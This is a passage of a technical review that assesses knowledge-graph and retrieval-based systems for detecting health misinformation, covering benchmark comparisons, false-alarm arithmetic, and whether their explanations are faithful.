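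In *Knowledge Graph informed Fake News Classification via Heterogeneous Representation Ensembles*, Koloski, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues (2021) tested the same classifier with text features, graph features or both. Their graph was a large part of Wikidata, a database that is general rather than medical. The program removes common words, including "not", from a post and finds the Wikidata concepts in what remains. It then looks up a list of numbers that summarises each concept's links, and averages the lists. As with DETERRENT's "has" links, the averaged list reflects what a post mentions but not what it claims.

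The table adds Sikosana's linear support vector machine, which used only counts of words and short strings of characters.

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy on Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Koloski) | Graph | 83.79% |
| Logistic regression (Koloski) | Text | 92.85% |
| Logistic regression (Koloski) | Text and graph | 93.69% |
| Neural network (Koloski) | Text and graph | 95.70% |
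| Support vector machine (Sikosana) | Text | 95.75% |

Adding the graph to the text raised the logistic regression's F1 from 0.932 to 0.940 and the number of items it classified correctly by about 18. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on how often the two versions disagreed, which Koloski and colleagues don't report. If the versions disagreed on 60 items, the one with the graph was right on 39 and the text-only one on 21, which is unlikely to be luck. If they disagreed on 200, the split was 109 to 91, which could easily be luck.

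The neural network did better still, but it has no text-only score, so we can't tell how much of its result is due to the graph. Sikosana's support vector machine matched it without a graph, classifying about one more item correctly. The support vector machine also beat Koloski's text-only logistic regression by 2.9 percentage points, more than three times the gain from the graph. Part of that difference may come from extra training data, because Sikosana also trained on the validation items. Even so, for posts like these, improving the text features is probably a better first step than building a graph.

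The graph-only score is surprisingly high for a program that doesn't use what posts claim. It suggests that the real and false items in Constraint mention different things, so a program can classify most of them by topic. When Koloski and colleagues ranked the features by how much they reveal about the labels, the top 200 for Constraint were mostly word patterns and simple counts, such as the number of punctuation marks. On their three other datasets, which were not medical, adding the graph to the text-only logistic regression raised F1 by 0 to 1.4 percentage points.

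### CogiGraph and its one-item lead

*Semantic knowledge graph fusion for fake news detection* (Dar, Hashmy and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest scores on Constraint. Its system, CogiGraph, uses a medical graph made from a COVID-19 ontology extended with triples from the abstracts and introductions of research papers. One program found the medical terms in these texts, and another extracted the relations.

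For each news item, CogiGraph extracts entities and relations in the same way and finds the most similar ones in the graph. It then averages the lists of numbers for these matches, giving closer matches more weight:

graph features = Σ (similarity × numbers of the match) / number of matches

The small transformer DistilBERT produces a second set of features from the text. A final network combines both sets and gives the verdict.

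CogiGraph classified 98.97% of the items correctly. The best competing system in the comparison, which had no knowledge graph, reached 98.92%, a difference of about one item on the official test set. The two systems have the same F1, 0.9892. The competing system also uses metadata and applies hand-made corrections to its verdicts, so it is not a pure text classifier. RoBERTa, a single transformer that uses only the text, reached 98.64%, or about seven fewer correct items than CogiGraph. Dar and colleagues also mention tenfold cross-validation, in which every item serves as a test item once, so it isn't clear that all these figures refer to the same items.

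Scores were already so high that a graph could add little. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) notes that a combination of three transformers reached an F1 of 0.9855 but placed only fifth among the competition's 160 teams. When systems make about 20 to 30 errors each, a few disputable labels can decide their ranking.

Dar and colleagues don't report a score for DistilBERT alone, so their results can't show what the graph contributed. To keep the graph accurate, they also added triples from the true training items but not from the false ones. The graph features therefore partly measure how similar an item is to true items in the training data, which a text classifier already learns from the labels. The similarity could also reflect an item's source, because the true items share reputable publishers.

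This design could even hurt the system. During training, only true items can match their own triples perfectly, so the final network might learn to rely too heavily on close matches, which new true items won't have. Leaving out each item's own triples during training would prevent this, but Dar and colleagues don't mention doing so.

### More recent comparisons

*Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) compares graph neural networks with ordinary classifiers on seven datasets, using the same word counts as input to every system to isolate what a graph adds. The graphs contain no medical facts. Each node is a text, linked to the two or five texts most similar to it. On a COVID-19 dataset, the best graph network had an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 74.9% for an ordinary neural network and 71.9% for logistic regression.

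If these gains are real, a graph can help a classifier without containing any medical knowledge. DETERRENT's graph could work partly in this way, because articles that mention the same entities are only two links apart. But the results for the ordinary classifiers look unreliable. The logistic regression's F1 has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the graph network. Two runs at 90% and one at 36%, for example, would give the logistic regression's average and spread. In that case, its typical run would have been about as good as the graph network, and its average would be low mainly because one run failed.

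Dhievaraj and Ramu (2026), in *Graph neural network-based biomedical misinformation detection with semantic consistency analysis*, come closer to the test that DETERRENT lacks. They combined text with a graph from UMLS, the drug database DrugBank and other medical sources. On ReCOVery, a set of about 2,000 news articles on COVID-19, the full system had a macro F1 of 89.8%, compared with 85.1% without the knowledge graph and 83.4% for BioBERT, a transformer trained on medical papers. The gain from the graph would be nearly 5 percentage points.

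There are several reasons to doubt these figures. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 96.3%, but the accuracies in the results average 88.4%. The ablation is also odd, because removing only the module that checks whether a claim is consistent with the graph lowered macro F1 to 83.0%, a bigger loss than removing the whole graph. Removing the graph should disable that module as well. The system also encodes the credibility of the source, which could give it an advantage over BioBERT that has nothing to do with medical facts.

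A test outside medicine found a smaller effect. *A Dynamic Knowledge Update-Driven Model with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that adds facts from real news to its graph and uses them to check later items about the same events. The updates raised accuracy by an average of 1%, even though the researchers reduced the other outside knowledge available for some items.

### When false articles are rare

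About 27% of the articles in DETERRENT's diabetes data are false, so 1,000 articles with the same mix would include 268 false ones and 732 true ones. With a recall of 85.0% and a precision of 84.5%, DETERRENT would catch 228 of the false articles and wrongly flag 42 of the true ones, a false-alarm rate of 5.7%.

A news service would probably see a much smaller share of false articles. If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of articles that are false, then

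share of flags that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 2% of articles are false, then among 1,000 articles DETERRENT would catch 17 of the 20 false ones and wrongly flag 56 of the 980 true ones, so only about 23% of its flags would be right. On cancer articles its false-alarm rate was lower, at 1.6%, and about 53% of its flags would be right. Even if a detector classified 99% of both true and false articles correctly, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

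The same calculation can change which system looks best. The table applies it to three systems from the diabetes test.

| System | F1 in the test | False-alarm rate | False articles caught, of 20 | True articles flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETERRENT | 0.847 | 5.7% | 17 | 56 | 23% |
| DETERRENT without the penalty for negative relations | 0.815 | 1.2% | 14 | 12 | 55% |
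| dEFEND without comments | 0.788 | 0.5% | 13 | 5 | 73% |

If nearly all articles were true, DETERRENT's F1 would fall to about 0.37, below the roughly 0.69 of dEFEND, which uses only text. DETERRENT scored higher in the original diabetes test because it caught more false articles, although it also raised more false alarms. Those false alarms lower F1 more when true articles far outnumber false ones.

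This doesn't prove that dEFEND is the better detector. dEFEND's false-alarm rate is based on about two wrongly flagged articles per run, so the true rate could be several times higher. An editor could also raise DETERRENT's threshold to get fewer false alarms, but Cui and colleagues don't report an AUC or results at other thresholds, so we can't tell how many false articles it would still catch. On cancer, DETERRENT had a higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate than CSI and dEFEND, so its lead there doesn't depend on the mix of true and false articles.

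### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether a graph helps requires at least running the same text model with and without it, on the same articles and with equal tuning effort. The text model should also be strong, because a graph can easily improve a weak classifier by supplying hints that a better one would find in the text. Koloski and colleagues' logistic regression meets the first condition but is not a strong text model.

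Researchers could also test whether the medical facts matter, or only the extra model components, by keeping the number and kinds of links but connecting them to random entities, which would make the facts nonsense. If the score stayed the same, the facts would have contributed nothing. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they damaged the graph behind FAITH, their method for checking medical answers using paths in a graph. They also replaced UMLS with two other medical graphs. The scores changed, but the ranking of the language models being checked stayed the same.

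The test articles should come from publishers that are absent from the training data. This may favour the graph, because house styles differ between publishers but medical facts do not. A system that actually uses those facts should lose less accuracy on a new publisher than a text classifier does. Random splits could hide some of the graph's value because they let text classifiers benefit from familiar styles.

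Dhievaraj and Ramu ran a similar test on claims that appeared after the training period. On ReCOVery, BioBERT's macro F1 fell from 83.4% to 79.1%, and that of the system with the graph fell from 89.8% to 87.0%. The smaller drop with the graph would be expected if medical facts stay useful for longer than wording, but the problems with the paper's other figures make it weak evidence.

In such a test, the graph must contain only facts that were available before the test articles appeared. Otherwise the system could use a correction written after the article came out. This is a particular risk for graphs like HC-COVID's, because workers can add facts about rumours that are already spreading.

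Researchers should also report results separately for different kinds of misleading article. *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling* argues that a lack of medical knowledge is not the main obstacle to detecting health misinformation. It found stories that used correct medical terms but described dangerous decisions, which a program can miss if it looks at entities or claims in isolation. A graph might help much more with an article that makes a plainly false claim about a drug than with a personal story of this kind, and a single average score would hide the difference.

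## The case for retrieving written evidence with a language model

If a program stores the Georgia State University study as (ginger extract, inhibits, tumour growth), it loses details such as "in mice" and "by 56%". A written summary can keep these details, and a language model can use them when it compares the summary with the ginger article.

Retrieval-augmented generation directly uses texts such as abstracts, guidelines and systematic reviews (studies that combine all the good evidence on a question), so nobody has to decide in advance which relations matter. KnowLife has no relation for "10,000 times more effective than" or "safe only at low doses", but a model can look for both in a text.

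Written evidence also helps with negative findings. A graph has to store "no significant difference" as a negative relation or leave it out, whereas a model that processes the paper's text can classify the evidence as insufficient because the trial had only 30 patients. New findings take less work to use, since a program can retrieve a paper as soon as PubMed lists it, before anyone has turned it into triples. The retrieved paper also gives readers a source to look up.

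### From an article to a verdict

CER (Combining Evidence and Reasoning) is a typical system of this kind. *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it checks single claims. *Combating Biomedical Misinformation through Multi-modal Claim Detection and Evidence-based Verification* (2025), by the same team, adds a step for web pages and videos.

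A language model first picks out the sentences on a web page that could affect medical or public health decisions. One sentence can contain several claims. *Beyond belief* (Zuo, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Flagellin shows therapeutic potential with H3N2, known as Aussie Flu." Flagellin, a bacterial protein, might work against the virus even if nobody calls H3N2 Aussie flu, so a program should check the two claims separately.

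Before looking for medical evidence, a program can check whether someone has already judged the claim. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists this check among the standard tasks of automated fact-checking. The check would be enough for the ginger claim, which Science Feedback has reviewed.

For a new claim, CER searches PubMed abstracts. One of its two search methods, BM25, looks for shared words and gives each text the score

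score = Σ idf(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / (f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × L))

The sum runs over the words t in the claim. f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, L is the text's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. The first factor gives rare words more weight:

idf(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of texts and n the number that contain the word. Suppose 2,000 of 20 million abstracts contain "ginger" and 2 million contain "cancer". With k = 1.2, two abstracts of average length could score as follows:

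| Abstract | Uses of "ginger" | Uses of "cancer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger extract tested on cancer cells | 3 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Trial of a new cancer drug | 0 | 5 | 3.9 |

The other method turns each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and looks for vectors that point in a similar direction. It can match different words with related meanings, such as "chemo" and "cisplatin". The two methods did about equally well in CER's tests. Neither determines whether a text supports or contradicts the claim, so the next step does that.

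CER ranks the 20 best results and passes up to three pieces of evidence to a language model, which writes a justification. A smaller classifier then reads the claim, the evidence and the justification, and labels the claim "true", "false" or "not enough information".

### SciFact, PUBHEALTH and HealthFC

Two datasets from 2020 did much to establish this approach. SciFact contains 1,409 expert-written claims based on research papers, such as "A deficiency of folate increases blood levels of homocysteine." PUBHEALTH covers broader public health claims and misinformation, which are closer to what appears in the news. HealthFC followed in 2024 with 750 claims based on people's online health searches. Medical professionals judged these claims against scientific evidence and labelled more than half "not enough information".

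In SciFact, the label "not enough information" means only that the dataset's small collection of abstracts has no evidence on the claim, while in HealthFC it means that good evidence does not exist or is conflicting. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) points out that researchers often give a model SciFact's marked evidence sentences instead of making it search. The evidence field is always empty for "not enough information" claims, so a model can label all of them correctly just by detecting the blank. HealthVer, a set of 14,330 pairs of claims and evidence from 2021, avoids this problem by supplying real but inconclusive passages.

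### What retrieval added in CER

CER's results look like strong support for retrieval. The table shows macro F1 scores for all three labels.

| System | HealthFC | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, a language model, without evidence | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Perplexity, a commercial search assistant | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| CER without training on labelled claims | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| CER with training | 69.9% | 61.1% |

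Barone and colleagues attribute the whole 29-percentage-point gain on HealthFC to the evidence. But their version "without evidence" has the same scores as Mixtral alone, so it apparently lacks the trained classifier too. Without training, CER beat Mixtral by 14 points, which suggests that evidence accounts for at most about half of the gain. CER's lead over earlier work is also small. HealthFC's creators had already reached 67.5%, and the test set has only 151 claims.

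A second ablation changed the prompt for the justification. Removing the evidence lowered the score on HealthFC to 40.1%, but removing the instruction to act as a doctor lowered it to 33.3%. It seems unlikely that this instruction matters more than all the medical evidence. Perhaps the classifier failed because the altered justifications no longer resembled the ones it was trained on.

On a third dataset, BioASQ-7b, CER scored 95.2% with evidence in the prompt and 91.6% without it. About 82% of the dataset's 745 claims are true and there are only two labels, so the evidence could add less.

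### An agent that searches PubMed

CER searches once for each claim. Newer systems let the language model write its own searches, look at the results and search again. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) describes one called BioCheck Agent. It searches PubMed up to five times, combining terms with AND and OR and retrieving up to five titles and abstracts each time. It then writes a report with evidence for and against the claim, a summary and a verdict.

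They compared it with models that had no search and with FIRE, an agent that uses Google. They also tested a version of CER's search with the same language models. The table shows accuracy on claims that are either true or false.

| Language model | Method | SciFact | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No retrieval | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | CER's search | 78.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | FIRE | 82.7% | 74.0% |
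| GPT-5.2 | BioCheck Agent | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No retrieval | 59.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | BioCheck Agent | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | BioCheck Agent with extra training | 90.1% | 77.4% |

PubMed searches raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on SciFact and 12 on HealthFC. The small open model Qwen3.5-4B gained about 20 points on both. These gains are better evidence for retrieval than CER's ablation, because the language model is the same with and without the searches. With extra training, Qwen3.5-4B beat GPT-5.2.

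The training used about 500 labelled SciFact claims. The model wrote several reports on each claim and learned to favour those with a higher reward:

reward = V + 0.5 × B + E − H

V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. B is the share of searches that use AND or OR. H is the share of cited evidence with an invented PubMed number or a quotation that doesn't match the abstract closely enough. E rewards good evidence and is the sum of two parts, one for supporting and one for refuting abstracts. For N abstracts on one side, it is

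(average evidence score) × (1 − e^(−N))

A second copy of Qwen3.5-4B scores how likely each abstract is to support or refute the claim, and scores of 0.5 or less count as zero. If a report has the right verdict, every search uses AND, and three supporting abstracts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, then E is 0.57 × 0.95 = 0.54. If one of the report's three quotations is invented, H is 0.33 and the reward is 1 + 0.5 + 0.54 − 0.33 = 1.71.

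Rewarding the verdict alone worked almost as well on SciFact, reaching 89.0% accuracy, but reached only 72.2% on HealthFC. The other rewards therefore seem to help on unfamiliar kinds of claims. The full reward also reduced invented evidence on SciFact by about 20 cases per 100 reports.

These accuracies still overstate how well the system would do on health news. Wang and colleagues left out every claim whose correct label was "not enough information", so declining to judge a claim always counted as wrong. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 seems to have declined often, since its macro precision on HealthFC was 84% but its recall only 54%. With BioCheck Agent, precision fell to 75% and recall rose to 71%, so part of the gain came from giving a definite answer more often.

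If the trained agent never answered "not enough information", its accuracy would fall from 77% on HealthFC's 327 true and false claims to about 34% on all 750 claims in the dataset. An agent for health news would also need training on unsettled claims.

FIRE's score on HealthFC has a different weakness. The dataset's claims come from published fact-checks, so a Google search could find the fact-check that contains the answer.

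### When the search finds the wrong papers

A passage can be on the right topic and still mislead the model. GPT-5.2 was less accurate on HealthFC with CER's search than with no evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method suits SciFact, whose claims come from PubMed abstracts, but not the more general claims in HealthFC.

Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, found a similar pattern in a test set of 1,752 claims from five datasets. They gave language models either the claim alone, the claim with retrieved PubMed abstracts, or the claim with the dataset's own reference evidence. The average macro F1 was 0.331 for the claim alone, 0.343 with the abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. So the models could use good evidence, but the search rarely found it. (Some of the reference evidence comes from news and expert guidance, and may state the answer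 more plainly than an abstract would.)

Deka and Singh also measured how much of the reference evidence's benefit the search recovered:

recovery = (P(retrieved) − P(claim only)) / (P(reference) − P(claim only))

Each P is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. If P is 0.4 for the claim alone, 0.5 with retrieved abstracts and 0.9 with reference evidence, the search has recovered 0.2 of the benefit of the reference evidence. A negative value means that the retrieved abstracts lowered the probability of the correct label.

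| Dataset | Recovery, classifiers | F1 of language models, claim only | F1 of language models, with abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 0.44 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | −0.03 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | −0.22 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | −0.38 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

Retrieval clearly helped on PubMedQA and SciFact, which are both based on research abstracts. It hurt performance on PUBHEALTH, where the answer may be in a news report or government document that PubMed doesn't contain. On HealthFC, it hurt the classifiers but helped the language models. HealthFC contributed only 73 of the test claims, so either result could change in a larger test.

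BioBERT scored highest in the comparison, with a macro F1 of 0.560, using only the wording of the claims. The best language model that retrieved abstracts and wrote out its evidence reached 0.431. BioBERT had trained on 14,254 claims from the same five datasets, so it could have learned which wording goes with which label in each dataset. Text classifiers have the same weakness when they learn a publisher's style. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well BioBERT would classify claims from elsewhere.

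One response to these results is to search only when searching is likely to help. Deka and Singh calculated that using retrieval only for PubMedQA and SciFact would raise the language models' F1 from 0.343 to 0.381. They chose the two datasets after seeing the results, so a real system would probably gain less. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a more practical rule. Its system splits a claim into small facts, compares them with the evidence it already has, and searches trusted websites only if the first judgement is uncertain.

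Searching more widely should also help, since Deka and Singh tested only PubMed and one way of searching it. But a better search would not remove all errors. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 14,274 claims, each paired with an article. Large models from Llama 3.3 to GPT-5 averaged between 71.7% and 73.6% accuracy. Some of the errors were due to bad claims or doubtful labels. When three people with biomedical training judged 100 similar claim-article pairs as supporting, neutral or contradicting, each matched the group's later consensus only 73 to 78 times.

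### Weak papers and conflicting papers

A checker can read a paper correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the paper is weak. Jin and colleagues describe two papers that disagree. A language model used one of them to write the claim that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than aminocaproic acid does. A search then found a second paper in which patients on aminocaproic acid lost the least blood. A checker that retrieved only one of these papers could confidently give either verdict, depending on which one it found.

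BioCheck Agent helpfully reports evidence on both sides, but its reward depends on how many abstracts support or refute a claim and how clearly, not on the quality of the studies. Three experiments on cells in dishes could earn a higher reward than one large trial in patients. This would favour bogus cures like ginger, which are backed mostly by laboratory studies.

Retrieval can take the strength of evidence into account better than a plain triple can, because an abstract usually describes the type of study. A program could rank systematic reviews above laboratory work, or ask the model to state whether the evidence comes from people. HealthFC also records the level of evidence behind its verdicts, which researchers could use to train and test models. Clinical guidelines are another source, but they need checking too. Jin and colleagues ran their program on citations in recent guidelines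 and examined 100 that it had flagged. In a significant proportion of these, the cited source did not support the statement.

### Evidence, memory and stated reasons

A language model may ignore the retrieved passages and answer from memory, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that memory isn't the main influence on the verdicts. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 was about 7 percentage points better than Qwen3.5-4B on SciFact and 11 points better on HealthFC. With BioCheck Agent, before the extra training, these gaps shrank to 1 and 2 points. If both models had relied mostly on memory, GPT-5.2 should have kept its lead.

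A model should not always follow the evidence it retrieves, though, because the search may return a fraudulent paper. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studies how models respond to medical evidence that researchers have deliberately made false. With two of its prompts, a model first flags implausible or dangerous statements in the text, then answers by considering both the flags and the evidence. This could stop the model from repeating an absurd claim, but could also make it reject a genuine discovery that contradicts what it learned in training.

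The written reason may also differ from what produced the verdict. In CER, the language model writes the justification but the classifier chooses the label, so the justification could support a claim that the classifier labels false. Barone and colleagues chose this design because they did not trust the language model's own verdicts. They also instruct the model to "Elaborate the scientific evidence to generate new information" and not to mention the passages directly, so readers can't easily tell which statements come from a paper.

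BioCheck Agent is easier to check because its reports include PubMed numbers and quotations. An automatic test can confirm that a quotation is real, but not that the verdict was based on it. Language models are also considerably worse than experts at writing fact-checking articles, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence, according to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*.

### Putting a graph back in

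Some systems give a language model facts from a graph instead of passages, or as well as them. *TrumorGPT* takes its facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and keeps entries with labels such as "disease" or "medicine". The program then looks for stored graphs that share triples with the one GPT-4 made from the claim:

similarity = triples in both graphs / triples in either graph

In the paper's example, the query contains (Moderna, prevents, COVID) and (Pfizer, treats, cancer). The stored graph contains the first triple and (A.Z., prevents, flu), where A.Z. presumably stands for AstraZeneca. The query and the graph share one of three distinct triples, so their similarity is 0.33. The score helps find facts on the same topic, but it can't establish that the whole query is true, because the shared triple is no evidence that Pfizer's vaccine treats cancer.

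TrumorGPT classified 88.5% of 600 health statements from PolitiFact correctly, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4 alone, a difference of 31 statements. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the knowledge graph, because TrumorGPT also had worked examples and newer information than GPT-4, and nobody tested a version that received the same information as ordinary text. Many of PolitiFact's health statements also concern politics and policy, so the result may not hold for claims about treatments.

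MedRAGChecker offers a more direct comparison because it judges each claim with and without a graph. When the text checker's probability p and the graph's score s strongly conflict, Ji and colleagues combine them through their log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × ln(p / (1 − p)) + (1 − β) × ln(s / (1 − s))

In the aspirin example, p was 0.93 and s was 0.05, which gives log-odds of 2.59 and −2.94. The combined probability was 0.18, so β must have been about 0.26, which gave the graph nearly three times the weight of the text. The rule applied to only 12.3% of the claims that the program could link to the graph.

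Ji and colleagues report that, on claims where the combined and text-only verdicts differed, people agreed with 69.8% of the combined verdicts and 63.4% of the text-only ones. These figures can't both be right as described. A person can't agree both that the evidence supports a claim and that it doesn't, so the two shares can't add up to more than 100%. The figures may refer to a broader set of claims, in which case a gain of about 6 percentage points is plausible but hard to interpret.

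When the graph changed a verdict, the new verdict was right in 72% of cases about a drug's side effects and 68% of cases about treatments. The graph made the verdict worse in 23% of cases about general lifestyle claims, where its loose connections led to errors. A graph may therefore be most useful as a second check on claims about drug safety.

A knowledge graph could add less to a stronger language model. MedRAGChecker's text checker combines three small models trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and its F1 for recognising contradictions, measured against those verdicts, was only 41%. A stronger model might have linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome without the graph, either from its training or by running a search. To test this, researchers would have to compare one strong model's results under three conditions: with the usual passages alone, with the graph's facts added as triples, and with the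 same facts added as text.

### From single claims to whole articles

BioCheck Agent has the strongest of these results, but it has been tested only on single claims, and Wang and colleagues leave news articles to future work. *Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?* (2024) presents SciNews, an earlier dataset that pairs about 2,400 whole science news stories with abstracts of coronavirus research. One of the paper's systems summarises the story, retrieves evidence and then judges whether the two agree. The stories come from trusted and untrustworthy sources, so a test on them would have to rule out that the model had merely recognised the source.

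TrumorGPT also made more errors on longer articles, partly because it had trouble identifying the main points. Its creators tested it on 50 PolitiFact articles that they had altered by removing facts or changing keywords.

A program must also combine its verdicts on the separate claims. The version of CER for web pages and videos calls a video fake if it finds at least one false claim. This rule classified all 40 videos in a small test correctly, but Barone and colleagues report no accuracy for written articles. The same rule could cause many false alarms on longer texts. If a checker wrongly rejects a share e of true claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an article with n true claims and no false ones is

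1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

TrumorGPT rejected 15% of PolitiFact's true statements. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 56% of sound articles with five claims each. To keep this below 5%, a checker could reject only about 1% of true claims. Until checkers are that accurate, showing an editor the doubtful claims and the evidence for each would be safer than labeling whole articles as false.

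## Whether the explanations can be trusted

An editor who sees only the verdict "false" must either accept it or check the article from scratch. An explanation should save some of that work, but only if it is medically true. It should also be faithful, meaning that it describes what determined the verdict. Even a true and faithful explanation may not help anyone judge the article.

An explanation can easily have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a text classifier flags the ginger article because of the words "killing cancer", and a language model then adds that ginger extract was about 40 times weaker than cisplatin in a laboratory test. This reason is true and useful but unfaithful, because the classifier would have flagged the article even if ginger had been the stronger of the two. A reader who sees it may trust the program's next verdict too much. If the program instead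 reported that it had flagged the article because of "killing cancer", the explanation would be faithful but would give the reader no information about ginger.

| Kind of explanation | Is it medically true? | Is it faithful to the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| A matching or conflicting triple | If the graph is right | Yes, if the lookup alone decides the verdict |
| A path through the graph | Each link may be true without supporting the claim | Yes, if the path determines the score |
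| Attention weights | No guarantee | Disputed |
| Words that changed the score | Single words are not medical facts | Approximately |
| A verdict on one criterion, such as costs | A reader can check it in the article | Only if the sentences shown produced the verdict |
| Reasons written by a language model | Only a check against the sources can tell | No guarantee |

None of these guarantees that an explanation is helpful. Researchers have to test that on people.

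### DETERRENT and the chaste tree berry

Cui and colleagues designed DETERRENT, which combines a text classifier with the medical graph KnowLife, partly to explain its verdicts. Their case study is an article suggesting that chaste tree berry, a herbal remedy, could help to cure type 1 and type 2 diabetes. It would supposedly do this by regenerating the pancreatic islets, which contain the cells that make insulin, and by making the liver more sensitive to insulin. DETERRENT correctly classified the article as misinformation. The explanation consists of four triples:

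| Triple | Is it true? | What it implies about the berry |
|---|---|---|
| (pancreatic islet, reduces risk for, diabetes) | Roughly, since healthy islets make insulin | If anything, it supports the article, because regenerating the islets should then help |
| (insulin, does not heal, diabetes) | Yes, in the sense that insulin controls diabetes without curing it | Nothing |
| (glucose, causes, diabetes mellitus) | Misleading, since high blood glucose is the defining sign of diabetes | Nothing |
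| (glucose, reduces risk for, insulin resistance) | Doubtful, since prolonged high glucose tends to make insulin resistance worse | Nothing |

None of the four triples mentions the chaste tree berry or refutes the claim that it cures diabetes. Cui and colleagues argue that the islet and insulin triples explain why the article is false, because the article exaggerated the effects of both. But the article's main claim is about the berry, so a relevant triple would be (chaste tree berry, does not heal, diabetes). Because DETERRENT's graph doesn't represent what an article claims, the same four triples could accompany an article that debunks the supposed cure.

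The insulin triple could even be dangerous, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive and a reader could take "does not heal" to mean that insulin doesn't work.

It is also unclear whether these triples had much influence on the verdict. The case study shows eight attention weights, from 0.0012 to 0.0124. If these are shares of attention, which add up to 1 for each relation, the links shown received at most about 3% of any node's attention for one relation, and links not shown received the rest. The weights also affect the verdict only indirectly, by changing which words count most.

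The paper's introduction has a similar problem in its example of an article, labelled as misinformation, that links sugary drinks to 11 kinds of cancer, including liver cancer. The accompanying triples are (sugar, creates risk for, nonalcoholic fatty liver disease) and (liver diseases, creates risk for, liver cancer). Together these suggest that sugar does raise the risk of liver cancer. Cui and colleagues object that the graph has no direct link between the two, but elsewhere they argue that an indirect path makes an article more credible.

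The best example in the introduction is an article claiming that a herbal supplement manages diabetes better than the drug metformin. The triple (herbal supplement, does not heal, diabetes) at least names the remedy and the disease, although it covers every herbal supplement. The example illustrates what a graph could offer, but Cui and colleagues don't present it as output from DETERRENT.

Averaged over all articles, attention weights on positive relations were higher in true articles, and those on negative relations were higher in false ones. This suggests that the network treats the two kinds of relation differently, but it doesn't show that any particular triple decided a verdict. The paper did not test the explanations on readers or doctors.

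### The dispute over attention weights

DETERRENT classifies an article using a sum of its words, weighted by attention. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that it is misleading to present the words with the largest attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, the same family as DETERRENT's text encoder. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

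Other measures of a word's importance included how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted and how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word. Kendall's τ was used to compare the word rankings. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. For a network that detects diabetes diagnoses in hospital notes, τ between attention and the sensitivity measure averaged 0.38 to 0.47. Given a random pair of words, the two measures therefore ranked the same word higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a simpler model that ignores word order, τ was 0.68, or about 84% agreement.

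Jain and Wallace then looked for alternative weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In a negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" instead and gave effectively the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Different attention weights can give the same prediction because the encoder represents each word in its context, so the numbers for "was" can also contain information about "waste". Suppose the numbers for "miracle" and "ginger" would each give a 90% probability that an article is fake. Any split of attention between the two words would then also give 90%, so a large weight on "ginger" would not show that the word was the reason for the prediction.

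Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the evidence on correlations but not the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights of a trained network separately for each text and had not shown that any network would learn such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one.

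The first test of whether attention mattered at all was to force the network to give every word the same weight. On the diabetes notes, this lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. When the network sorted news articles by topic, F1 barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960), so attention could explain very little there.

One test passed the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The weights helped that model, which suggests they were not arbitrary.

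| Weights used by the simpler model | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from a network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

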